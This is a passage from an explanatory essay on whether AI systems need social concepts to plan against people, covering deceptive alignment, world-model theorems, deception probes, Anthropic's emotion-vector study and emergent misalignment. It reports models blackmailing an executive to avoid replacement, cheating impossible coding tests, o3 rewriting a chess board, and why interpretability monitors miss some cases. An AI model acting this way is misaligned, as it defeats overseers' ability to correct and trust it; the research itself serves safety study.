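Carlsmith also distinguishes a system that malfunctions from one that resists correction. Nuclear fallout is hard to clean up, but it doesn't plan to evade the clean-up. He imagines an AI that runs an electricity grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of them during certain storms. It may do serious harm, but it doesn't hack into other computers or resist the engineers who come to replace it. In his view, the power such a system already has limits the harm it can do, and it is hard to see why people would not notice and correct the problem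 before it became catastrophic.

Smallpox is a difficult case for this view. Carlsmith grants that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer analogy than fallout. The smallpox virus represented nothing, yet it kept killing people for centuries after they began trying to stop it. It disappeared only when people organised a vaccination campaign that it could not adapt to. An entity without a world model can therefore do enormous harm despite resistance, though it may have trouble doing so permanently.

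The harm a system can do without gaining more power also depends on how much power people have already given it. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on deception in trained systems, recounts a scenario by Paul Christiano in which automated systems run so much of the world that nobody could recover if many failed together. In his scenario, the systems turn on people when they get the opportunity. But copies of the same grid controller could also fail together because of a shared flaw, without any of them planning it. The scale claim is therefore most plausible for a system that starts with little power and has to take more from people who resist.

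A system carrying out a large-scale plan against people would need different knowledge for different steps. Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking include making backup copies, breaking out of a contained environment, impersonating people and manipulating political debate. Copying a file requires knowledge of computers, and may also require predicting people's behaviour if somebody reads the logs. Impersonating someone requires predicting what other people will believe.

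Carlsmith deliberately leaves open what form the knowledge takes. He requires only that the system resemble a planner closely enough that others can predict its behaviour by treating it as one. The system could even consist of parts that each lack strategic awareness. For example, a company might automate its chief executive's job by using one program to propose plans, another to forecast earnings and a third to predict whether a panel of judges would find a plan legal and ethical. Together, the programs would plan strategically, even though none of them had the company's earnings as its goal.

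He also warns against assuming that a machine needs whatever humans use for the same task, because such predictions have a poor record. Self-driving cars, for example, manage with a much less broad understanding of what is going on than people might have expected driving to require.

### Behaving well until training ends

A system could evade human oversight by behaving well for as long as people are checking it. Hubinger and colleagues analysed what this would require in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a trained system a *mesa-optimizer* if it searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own, and they call the objective that training rewards the *base objective*. *Deceptive alignment* occurs when the two objectives differ and the system scores well in training so that it can pursue its own objective later.

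Their example is an agent on a grid. Training rewards it for going to corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over five runs. If it goes to B in either of the first two runs, the training process permanently changes its objective to A. Nobody modifies it after the second run, and the agent knows all of this. If it goes to B in the first run, it reaches B once and then goes to A in the other four. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times.

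Hubinger and colleagues propose three conditions for deceptive alignment:

- The system's objective must extend beyond the next modification. Otherwise it has no reason to influence what happens afterwards, and it goes to B at once.
- It must be able to model the fact that something is selecting it to achieve a particular objective, and have some idea of what that objective is. Otherwise it sees no connection between this run and later ones.
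- It must expect the threat of modification to go away eventually. Otherwise it gains nothing by waiting.

Even a faint expectation that the checks will stop may be enough to make waiting worthwhile. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the checks stop after the second run and a 90% chance that they continue throughout. If it waits two runs and then goes to B, it gets there three times if the checks have stopped and once if they haven't. That averages 1.2 visits, compared with one if it doesn't wait.

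None of these conditions requires a concept of a mind. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that the system need not infer that a training process exists, as long as it models the selection pressure. The agent on the grid needs to know that going to B early means fewer visits later, and a farmer has the same kind of knowledge about sowing before the last frost. So an agent could be deceptively aligned without any social concept.

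The agent could hardly learn this strategy by trial and error, though. The robot hand learned to hover in front of the ball because evaluators rewarded hovering. But on the grid, training rewards only visits to A, and the visits to B come after training has stopped. No feedback strengthens the plan of waiting, so the agent has to foresee the benefit. Hubinger and colleagues likewise think that a system would struggle to discover by exploration that the threat can end. It would have to work this out by reasoning or start with some expectation that the selection pressure will end.

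They describe several ways a system might learn about the pressure it is under. Training can supply the information in small pieces, because knowing a little more about the base objective helps the system score better. The system might also work out its situation from its inputs, for example if developers give it data about current AI so that it can forecast technology shares. A much more advanced system might notice that its own abilities seem well designed for some purpose.

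Outside the grid, people decide when training ends. They test a system before releasing it, watch it afterwards, and can retrain or withdraw it if they dislike what they see. To pick a time when it can act against them undetected, a system has to predict what they will notice. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, include this kind of knowledge in *situational awareness*, the ability to identify and use knowledge about oneself and one's circumstances. A system with high situational awareness would know which behaviour its supervisors are looking for and which would make them unhappy. It could then behave as intended most of the time and exploit mistakes in the feedback only where it predicted that nobody would notice.

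Ngo and colleagues call Charles Ofria's digital organisms a precursor to deceptive alignment, but the organisms needed many generations to get past a changed test. A system that could predict what a tester would check might get past a new test on its first attempt. So deceptive alignment does not require a model of people, but without one it would probably not last if supervisors kept changing their methods.

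### Whether a capable planner would question its goals

Thorstad's wise fool problem is that a system that understands people well enough to defeat them might also understand why it shouldn't. The philosophers Müller and Cannon had already made a related objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They accept two premises of the usual argument for catastrophe. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. But they think the word "intelligence" has a different meaning in each premise.

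They argue that "intelligence" in the premise about losing control means *general intelligence*, which is like a human's but greater. In the premise about goals, it means *instrumental intelligence*, or skill at achieving a goal that someone else has set. A chess program has a lot of instrumental intelligence but threatens nobody, because it considers only chess moves. To become dangerous, it would have to consider things outside the game, such as its electricity supply or its opponent's psychology.

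Müller and Cannon compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They see no reason why a machine that can widen its view like this would stop before asking whether its goal is worth pursuing.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. According to the usual argument, it might conclude that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, or by killing everyone, but it would never conclude that it ought to keep promises or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this distinction between what the program could and could not conclude is arbitrary.

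The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a thought can be "accessible" to a machine in two senses. The machine can consider whether the thought is true, or it can also conclude that it is. He grants that a superintelligent Go program could consider any moral thought that people can. But if "better" means "more games won" to the program, then "keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things equal" is false, and a more intelligent program is less likely to accept it because greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe false claims.

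Häggström thinks reflection doesn't help, because the machine can only compare goals by the standard of its present goal. An AI with the goal of making paperclips would switch to protecting ecosystems only if it predicted that the switch would produce more paperclips, and usually it would predict the opposite. He describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds, but offers a mountain of them if the first AI switches goals. The first AI then switches because that leads to more paperclips.

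He concedes that his reply would fail if three contested philosophical views were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three are. He also admits that his reply is somewhat circular, because he assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal.

Häggström's reply shows that a machine could understand morality and still ignore it, but not that the machines people actually train will have one fixed goal against which to judge all others. People often revise a goal because it conflicts with something else they care about, and a machine with several goals could do the same. For the scale claim, what matters more is something the two sides agree on. Häggström allows the machine every thought that is open to people, and Müller and Cannon remark that superintelligent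 planning would seem to require an understanding of agents and their intentions. They disagree about whether such a machine would be moved by what it understood. (Müller and Cannon also accept that a purely instrumental AI could do very significant damage, though they think this would be a different problem from the one that the usual argument describes.)

### A theorem about world models

All these arguments assume that a capable agent predicts the results of its actions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks questioned this in his 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation". *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) summarises his proposal as the claim that the world is its own best model and that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from a loop of perceiving and acting. A robot of this kind could avoid a guard by turning away whenever it saw him, without predicting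 where he would be in ten minutes.

Richens and colleagues proved that this approach has a limit. They consider an environment with a finite number of states, all fully visible to the agent. When the agent takes an action in one state, the environment moves to another state with a fixed probability *P*. They define a world model as a set of estimates of these probabilities.

The simplest goal is to reach a particular state, either immediately or eventually. Longer goals combine several of these in sequence, and some goals can be met by completing any one of several sequences. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either carry out a series of repairs on a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The *goal depth*, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The *failure rate*, *d*, measures how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent. At *d*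 = 0.1, the agent must achieve a goal at least 72% of the time if the best possible agent would achieve it 80% of the time.

Suppose an agent has a failure rate of at most *d* on every goal up to depth *n*. The theorem states that anyone who can set it goals and see its choices can estimate each probability *P* with an error no larger than

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *d*)))

The proof works by giving the agent either-or choices. For example, a robot can knock on an office door, which someone opens 30% of the time. An experimenter offers it two ways to succeed. It can press a red button, then knock 25 times and get at most *k* answers, or press a green button, then knock 25 times and get more than *k*. The button it presses first shows which outcome it is aiming for.

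The experimenter repeats the question with a different *k* each time. When *k* is 6, the chance of getting at most six answers is 34%, so a perfect robot presses green. When *k* is 7, the chance of getting at most seven is 51%, so it presses red. Dividing 7 by the 25 knocks gives an estimate of 0.28, close to the true 0.3. Because the two options are almost equally good at 7, a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 might not switch until *k* is 8, which would give an estimate of 0.32. The experimenter can make these estimates without looking inside the robot or watching it knock.

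Each knock involves two sub-goals, one for knocking and one for the result, and pressing the button adds another, so 25 knocks make a goal of depth 51. For a reaction with a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the formula gives a maximum error of about 0.105 at depth 51 and 0.033 at depth 501. Even with a failure rate of 0.9, the error at depth 501 is at most 0.1, so a poor agent still reveals a good deal if its goals are long enough.

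For rare reactions, however, the allowed error can exceed the probability itself. If someone opens the door after only 1% of knocks, the formula allows an error of about 0.021 at depth 51. All 25 of the robot's knocks will go unanswered 78% of the time (0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.778), so its best bet is that nobody will answer. It would make the same bet if the door never opened, so it need not have learned that anyone ever answers. The robot would have to knock 69 times for at least one answer to be more likely than none, which corresponds to a goal of depth 139.

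The same gap could matter in a conflict with people. A night guard who checks the power cable one night in a hundred might foil a robot's plan, yet the robot could perform very well on goals of moderate length without having learned that he ever checks it. The robot might still know about the guard's habit, but the theorem shows that its performance on those goals doesn't guarantee this.

Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. For goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem's assumptions rule out. But the researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit world model and plan with it.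 The experiment shows that the method can recover a model from an agent's choices, but it doesn't show that an agent designed without a model would develop one.

Their second theorem covers short-sighted agents, whose goals all concern the very next state. Even a perfect short-sighted agent need not have learned any of the probabilities. If knocking and ringing the bell are equally likely to get an answer, a robot that knocks is making the best possible choice whether that likelihood is 30% or 80%, so you can't tell from its choice which figure is right. A social media feed that maximises the next click has to identify which post will attract more clicks, but not how many. Such a feed can still change its users by accident, so short-sighted systems can do harm without a world model in this sense.

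### From predicting people to ideas about them

People are part of the environment of any agent that works among them. If an office met the theorem's assumptions, an agent that could pursue long and varied goals there would have to encode how often its colleagues open doors, approve requests and unplug machines. Brooks's purely reactive robot could not be that versatile unless its reactions contained the same information. This supports the idea that a system needs to predict people before it can carry out an ambitious plan against them. Showing that it also needs concepts such as belief or authority would take further argument.

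The theorem recovers the world model from the agent's choices, so it shows only that the information is visible in behaviour. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses the model to plan, or what it knows about its environment in any deeper sense. A table that listed the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem. No real system could store such a table, since 25 knocks alone can produce over 33 million sequences of answers. A practical system would instead keep a running count of the answers. Limits on storage push a system towards compact representations like this count, but the theorem does not specify which ones.

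It also assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment, but a person's suspicion isn't visible. If the roboticist wore a badge that turned amber whenever he became suspicious, a robot could learn that he goes to the switch more often when the badge is amber. It would be predicting his behaviour from a colour, without any idea of what he thought. Without the badge, it would have to infer his suspicion from earlier events, such as whether he was in the room when it touched the cable. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) assumes that agents usually see only part of their environment, which is more realistic. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables in that case, and other people's beliefs are hidden variables.

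The theorem makes two further assumptions that fit people badly. It assumes fixed probabilities, which rules out a colleague who opens the door less often after catching the robot in a lie, unless his distrust is part of the visible state. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent shutdown and human extinction. Turner's power-seeking theorems treat shutdown as a state that the agent never leaves, so the two results, as they stand, cannot both apply to the same robot.

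The theorem also does not cover a robot with a single fixed goal, because its proof depends on giving the agent many different goals. A 2024 result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which Richens and colleagues discuss, comes closer to this case. They showed that an agent that can adapt to a sufficiently large set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. People who kept changing their defences would force a hostile system to adapt in roughly this way, whatever its goal was.

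Whether such a system would have anything like a concept of belief depends partly on how compactly it encodes its predictions. Suppose the roboticist could discover that the robot has tampered with its cable in ten ways, such as seeing it happen, reading a log or hearing about it from a colleague. Once he knows, he behaves differently in ten kinds of situation. The robot could learn all 100 combinations separately, or it could keep one internal variable that any of the ten discoveries switches on and that changes its predictions in all ten situations. The shared variable needs only 20 links. If someone then installed a camera, giving the roboticist an eleventh way to find out, a robot with the shared variable would have to learn one new link instead of ten.

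That variable has the same function as the thought "he knows", however the machine encodes it. A system that had learned the 100 combinations separately would lack the variable, so calling it a social concept doesn't make the claim about scale true by definition. An experimenter could tell the two systems apart by teaching each one a single consequence of the new camera and checking whether it correctly predicted the other nine.

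A system might instead divide up the world in a way that no person would. For example, a robot might have a single variable for "the power may go off soon" that covered both a suspicious roboticist and an approaching storm. That would be enough to decide when to charge a spare battery. It would fail once the robot could gain by treating the two differently, since a false log entry might reassure the roboticist but won't stop the storm. To mislead him on purpose, the robot has to predict how his behaviour depends on what he has seen and been told. A system can therefore protect itself, and perhaps overpower much weaker people, using categories quite unlike ours. But to deceive alert people in new ways over a long period, it probably needs something that works much like a concept of belief.

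Carlsmith describes a game of hide-and-seek that shows how far a system might get without representing abstract social concepts. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents, rewarding the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for finding them. The seekers learned to use ramps to get past the hiders' barriers, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away in advance. The hiders may have learned only that rounds went better when the ramps were locked up. An observer could still say that they were depriving the seekers of an option, because the ramps were of no obvious use to the hiders.

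Some evidence suggests that machines learn familiar concepts when those concepts are useful. Ngo and colleagues cite research that found a range of human chess concepts, including king safety, in AlphaZero, which had learned only by playing against itself. But the researchers were looking for concepts that people already had, so their method could have missed any that people lack. Every chess player also faces the same board and rules, which may make different players more likely to find the same ideas useful.

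The names people would give a system's concepts make no difference to the harm it can do, but they matter to anyone inspecting it. A developer who searched only for a feature labelled "deception" might miss a variable that served the same function under a different description. It would be safer to search by function, changing what a person in a test scenario has seen and checking which internal states change with it. The developer could then alter those states directly and see whether the system's plans changed.

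## Social concepts found inside language models, 2023 to 2026

Since about 2023, researchers have been able to search language models for representations of social concepts, alter them and check whether harmful behaviour changes. They have found representations of many such concepts, including belief, deception and desperation, but have had more difficulty showing that a harmful act depends on any of them.

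### Why predicting text teaches a model about people

Given the beginning of a document, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts the model to assign a higher probability to the token that actually came next in the document. If the model assigned that token probability *p*, its penalty is −log₂ *p* bits.

Suppose that in a story Anna leaves her keys in the drawer, Ben moves them to the cupboard while she is out, and Anna comes back and looks for them in the drawer. A language model that tracks only where the keys are might predict the last word as "cupboard" with 90% probability and "drawer" with 10%, for a prediction loss of 3.3 bits. If it also tracks what Anna has seen, it can reverse those probabilities and reduce the loss to 0.15 bits. Novels, emails and court reports are full of people who don't know something,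 so a single internal variable for a character's belief reduces the loss in all of them, much as a single variable for the roboticist's suspicion helped the robot.

Representing emotions also helps a model predict text. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of research on the company's Claude models, points out that angry and satisfied customers write different messages, and that guilt changes what a character in a story does next. After this first stage of training, developers train the model to play a character, usually a helpful assistant. They can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so the model may fill the gaps with what it has learned about people. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance.

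Summerfield and colleagues are sceptical of most claims about scheming machines, but they think it reasonable to assume that models can copy and generalise the strategies people use to deceive each other and grab power in the training text. However, a model could also predict a good deal of text using thousands of narrow rules, without a general concept of deception. Researchers have to examine a model's internal activity to find out whether it has learned the general concept or only the narrow rules.

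### Reading deception from a model's activity

A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers attached to it, often several thousand long. The simplest probes multiply each number *h* by a weight *w* and add up the results:

*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

A positive score might mean "false" and a negative one "true". To build probes for sabotage and unspoken deception, *Telling FIBS* (2026) takes a set of transcripts, sets *y* = +1 for those that contain a falsehood and *y* = −1 for the others, and looks for the weights that make the average of

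log(1 + e^(−*ys*))

as small as possible. A falsehood with a score of 2 adds a penalty of about 0.13, while an honest transcript with the same score adds 2.13. Only the probe learns, and the language model stays as it was. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares several kinds of probe, including one that needs no fitting. It averages the activity for deceptive answers, averages the activity for honest ones, and uses the difference as its weights.

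Early probing studies mostly looked for representations of truth. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity, and it did so with high accuracy. In 2024, another group used a model's internal activity to determine whether a character in a story held a true or false belief.

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, tested deception probes on six open models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They told each model to write a persuasive argument for either the right or the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then trained a probe to distinguish the two kinds of argument using the model's internal activity at the end of each. The probes did no better than guessing on the smallest models, but were right 70–80% of the time on ordinary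 models with 7 billion parameters or more. Accuracy passed 90% on a version trained to reason at length before answering.

The study gives no separate figure for false alarms, which matter a great deal when deception is rare. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 90% of deceptive answers and 90% of honest ones, and one answer in a hundred is deceptive. Out of 10,000 answers, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 990, so only one flagged answer in twelve would be deceptive.

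It's also unclear whether these probes detected deception or just the instruction to defend a wrong answer. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that asking for incorrect arguments may not capture true deception. In a side result, an automated judge classed 66.5% of the smallest Qwen model's arguments as deceptive, but a probe could not pick them out. This bears on the strict claim because it suggests that a small model can write misleading text on request without any sign of deception that a linear probe can find. The model may still encode that information nonlinearly.

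In the larger models, information about deception was spread across many directions. Boxo and colleagues trained a probe to detect deception, deleted the direction it used from the model's activity, and trained another probe on what remained. Repeating this, they found about 20 such directions in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in two of the bigger ones. Some of these may represent features that merely accompany deception, such as a more insistent style. Even so, a researcher who deletes one direction and sees no change in behaviour can't conclude that the model doesn't use the concept, because other directions may still represent it.

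### From finding a concept to changing it

Probes find only what researchers think to look for. A sparse autoencoder starts without labels. It is a second network that rebuilds the model's activity *h* from a few features on a very long list, and it learns by minimising

|*h* − *ĥ*|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

where *ĥ* is the rebuilt activity and each *f* is the strength of one feature, never below zero. The first term penalises a poor copy and the second penalises using many features at once, with λ setting the balance. Researchers then examine the passages that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name. In 2024, Anthropic used the method on Claude 3 Sonnet and found features connected with deception and power-seeking among millions of others.

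Sparse autoencoders are popular partly because of a theory that networks have too few neurons to give each concept its own, so they represent unrelated concepts with the same ones. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread the early evidence for this, and that most neurons can be understood on their own. If so, a list of features from a sparse autoencoder may be a poor substitute for studying the network directly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but worked about as well as trained methods for changing a model's behaviour.

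Neither a probe nor a sparse autoencoder shows that a model uses what it has found. For that, researchers turn to *steering*, which adds a direction *v* to the activity while the model is running:

*h*′ = *h* + *av*

A negative *a* subtracts the direction. If the behaviour then changes as expected for that concept, the model can use the direction to produce its output. Researchers have steered models with concepts ranging from a single emotion to a malicious persona.

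Steering adds a vector to a model's internal activity. Anthropic measures the strength of steering relative to the average length of the activity vector at that point in the model, so a strength of 0.5 adds a vector half that length. Adding a vector that large can put the model into a state it would never reach on its own. Steering results are therefore more convincing when the same direction also becomes active during the behaviour without steering.

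### Emotion concepts in Claude

Anthropic's April 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues) looked for both kinds of evidence. An emotion concept counts as a social concept whether or not the model feels anything, and Anthropic does not claim that it does.

The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud". They had the model write 1,200 one-paragraph stories for each emotion, a dozen on each of 100 topics, for a total of more than 200,000. They fed the stories back through the model and averaged its activity from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for "desperate" is the average over the desperate stories minus the average across all the emotions. They then removed from the vectors the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral text, since these might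 be unrelated to emotion.

To check whether the vectors responded only to emotional words, the researchers tested them on a large collection of other documents and found that each responded most strongly to passages about the corresponding emotion. They also wrote prompts that implied an emotion without naming it, such as a message from someone who has been out of work for 18 months and has just received an eviction notice.

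The most convincing check changed a single digit in a user's message. The user said they felt great after taking some Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for help getting more. When the dose rose from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, a vector for "terrified" became more active in the model's later layers, although the user sounded just as cheerful. Early layers showed no clear difference. The vector was responding to a danger the user hadn't noticed, which matching against a list of frightened words could not have detected.

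The same vectors represent different people's emotions. While the model processes a user's message, they mostly reflect the user's feelings or the situation the user describes. Just before the reply, they switch to the tone of the assistant's answer. Activity just before the reply predicted the reply's emotional content with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for activity at the end of the user's message. The vectors track whichever emotion matters for the next stretch of text, and Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting mood. The model can recover a character's feelings from earlier tokens when needed.

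To test whether the vectors affected choices, the researchers had the model choose between every pair of activities from a list of 64, presenting each pair in both orders. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score lower (−0.74). The researchers then steered the model with these vectors while it processed half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time would be chosen 77% of the time after the first shift and 15% after the second. Across 35 emotions, the vectors that best predicted the model's preferences also changed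 them most when used for steering.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) disputes the comparison with living things. It argues that the brain patterns for each human emotion vary, and that human emotions reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas Claude's vectors only adjust its output. This is a good reason to be careful with the phrase "functional emotions", but it makes little difference to the harm a model does if it blackmails someone.

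### Blackmail and impossible tests

In the blackmail test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at an invented company. The emails reveal that the company is about to replace Alex with another AI system, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The researchers used an early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. (The released model rarely does so.)

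The "desperate" vector first became active as the model processed desperate emails from other people, including the executive's plea to a colleague to keep quiet. It rose again as the model wrote its own response, and peaked when the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained and chose blackmail. It returned to normal when the model went back to routine email. Steering with "desperate" raised the rate of blackmail, and steering with "calm" lowered it. Subtracting "calm" produced some extreme replies, including one that described the choice as "blackmail or death".

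Two other results complicate the link between negative emotions and harmful behaviour. Adding a moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair, which removed its leverage. A researcher who counted only blackmail might wrongly conclude that strong anger made the model safer, even though exposing the affair also harms the executive. Subtracting "nervous" increased blackmail too, perhaps because nervousness had been restraining the model, whereas adding "calm" reduced it. Each vector's effect seems to depend on how people with that emotion typically behave in the training text and on how strongly the researchers apply the vector.

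The other test used programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly. One task was to write a function that added up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The model's first solution was correct but too slow. It then wrote a shortcut that relied on a mathematical property shared by all the test lists, which passed the tests but would fail on lists without that property. The "desperate" vector rose after each failure, peaked as the model considered cheating and fell once the tests passed. Here too, adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating and adding the "calm" vector reduced it.

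When the researchers subtracted "calm", the model cheated more often, and the cheating came with capital letters, outbursts and cheers. When they added "desperate", cheating rose just as much, but in some cases the model's written reasoning stayed composed and methodical. An emotion concept can therefore affect a model's behaviour without appearing in its writing, so checking only the text for signs of panic would miss some cases.

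This is strong evidence for the influence claim in one model. When the researchers strengthened a concept without changing the emails or tasks, harmful behaviour became more frequent, and strong anger also changed the form it took. A general disturbance of the network would not easily explain why "desperate" and "calm" had opposite effects in both tests.

### Whether the act needs the concept

Even if steering Claude towards desperation makes blackmail more common, Claude may not need to represent desperation to blackmail someone. Suppose a model has two independent processes that can each lead to blackmail, one through desperation and the other through a calculation that threats work. If each leads to blackmail in 12% of runs, the model blackmails someone in about 23%. If steering raised the first process to 60% of runs, the blackmail rate would rise to about 65%. But removing that process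 altogether would still leave blackmail in 12% of runs, more than half the original rate.

The effect of "calm" doesn't settle this either, since calm might block both processes. The blackmail test also involves several ideas about people. To expect a threat to work, the model has to predict that the executive wants to hide the affair and will give something up to do so. This prediction is the part that matters for the scale claim, but the steering experiments changed the emotion and left the prediction in place, so they don't show whether the model would still blackmail without that prediction.

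Suppressing a feature comes closer to testing whether a behaviour requires it. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered them all correctly. When they added a sentence before each question suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1% (62 correct). It recovered to 93% (120 correct) when they suppressed a single feature connected with refusal.

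Goel and colleagues traced the effect to *attention*, the process by which a model draws on information from earlier tokens. Features that detected harm combined with the refusal feature to reduce attention to the correct answer, and the model often picked the other one. Most of the wrong answers therefore depended on the refusal feature, at least in this setting. Accuracy was near 50%, which guessing would also produce. This fits a mechanism that only reduces attention to the correct answer, although an onlooker might say that the model was deceiving a dangerous user. The harm features might represent the user's intentions, or they might respond to any talk of crime and injury. Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat the work as preliminary, like results that a colleague mentions at a lab meeting.

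Removing a broad concept such as deception would be much harder, since a researcher might have to find many copies of it. Shone and Dunlap studied methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge and found that most of them seemed to hide it instead. A model that kept misleading people after such a procedure might therefore still have the concept.

### The lesson from ape language

In 2025, before the emotion study, Summerfield and colleagues raised a more basic objection by comparing research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird", which observers took as evidence that she could combine words into new phrases. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results from a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. He documented every session, analysed the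 signs statistically, and found instead that Nim's trainers had been unknowingly giving him cues and that his strings of signs had no grammar. In one 16-sign "sentence", Nim just kept asking for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in much of the work on scheming. Striking anecdotes get more attention than rates, and many studies lack a control condition or a clear theory of what would count as scheming. In one experiment, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to certain questions and presented the wrong answers as a warning about models that hide their abilities. A simpler explanation is that models follow instructions. In another, a chess-playing model counted as cheating if it made an unexpected move, which might only have been a bad move. (The more serious charge survived, since OpenAI's o3 tried to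 rewrite the board in 74% of games.)

They also criticised an earlier Anthropic study in which models resorted to blackmail. The study's fictional scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under heavy pressure, so the study could not show how often a model would resort to blackmail in ordinary use. In their view, a model playing a blackmailer reveals no more about its own desires than an actor playing a gangster.

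The emotion study meets some of these objections. It reports a base rate rather than a single alarming transcript, and it compares the same model on the same tasks with and without a change to one vector, a much better control than most earlier work had. "Desperate" refers to a pattern of activity that anyone with access to the model can measure, so the word no longer depends on an observer's impression. The scenario is still artificial, though, and a rate of 22% in an invented company does not estimate the rate in a real one.

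It also does not refute the comparison with an actor. Anthropic accepts that the model is playing a character and uses much the same comparison to explain its results. Summerfield and colleagues doubt that the model has aims of its own because it is playing a role, while Anthropic thinks the role is why concepts learned from human text affect what the model does. Both can be right, because a model playing a character who makes threats would actually send them if it had access to a real email account, even if it had no aims of its own. Summerfield and colleagues' point about the scenario matters more for estimating danger, because a model's behaviour in one scenario is a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

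### Monitors that are not yet reliable

The composed cheating shows why developers want to inspect a model's internal activity as well as its words. The need has grown as models have become better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports this improvement in Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models. It also notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

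For years, the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team was to break networks into understandable parts and explain how those parts produce behaviour. A complete account has proved difficult, and according to Lindsey's post of 3 December 2026, the team no longer expects to achieve one soon. It now gives priority to work that could improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier and described it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

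*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. The researchers trained one copy of a model to describe a piece of activity in words and a second copy to rebuild the activity from the description. The closer the match, the more information the description must contain. During checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used the tool to find concepts that the model had not put into words, including a belief that it was being tested. Because the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, they confirmed their main cases by independent methods. Like a probe, the tool shows only what someone can decode from the activity.

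Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey says they are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An alarm gives investigators a good place to start, but the absence of one is much less informative, because the monitor may miss the relevant concept or the model may do harm without representing it.

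## Narrow training that makes a language model broadly malicious, 2025 to 2026

The researchers who steered Claude towards desperation strengthened a concept deliberately, but a developer can also do this by accident when training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples. The model may then behave maliciously on subjects the examples did not cover, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. This effect is a useful test of the influence claim because researchers know what the examples taught and can look for what makes the harmful behaviour spread to other subjects.

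### Insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. They *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small, specialised data set. The data consisted of 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it.

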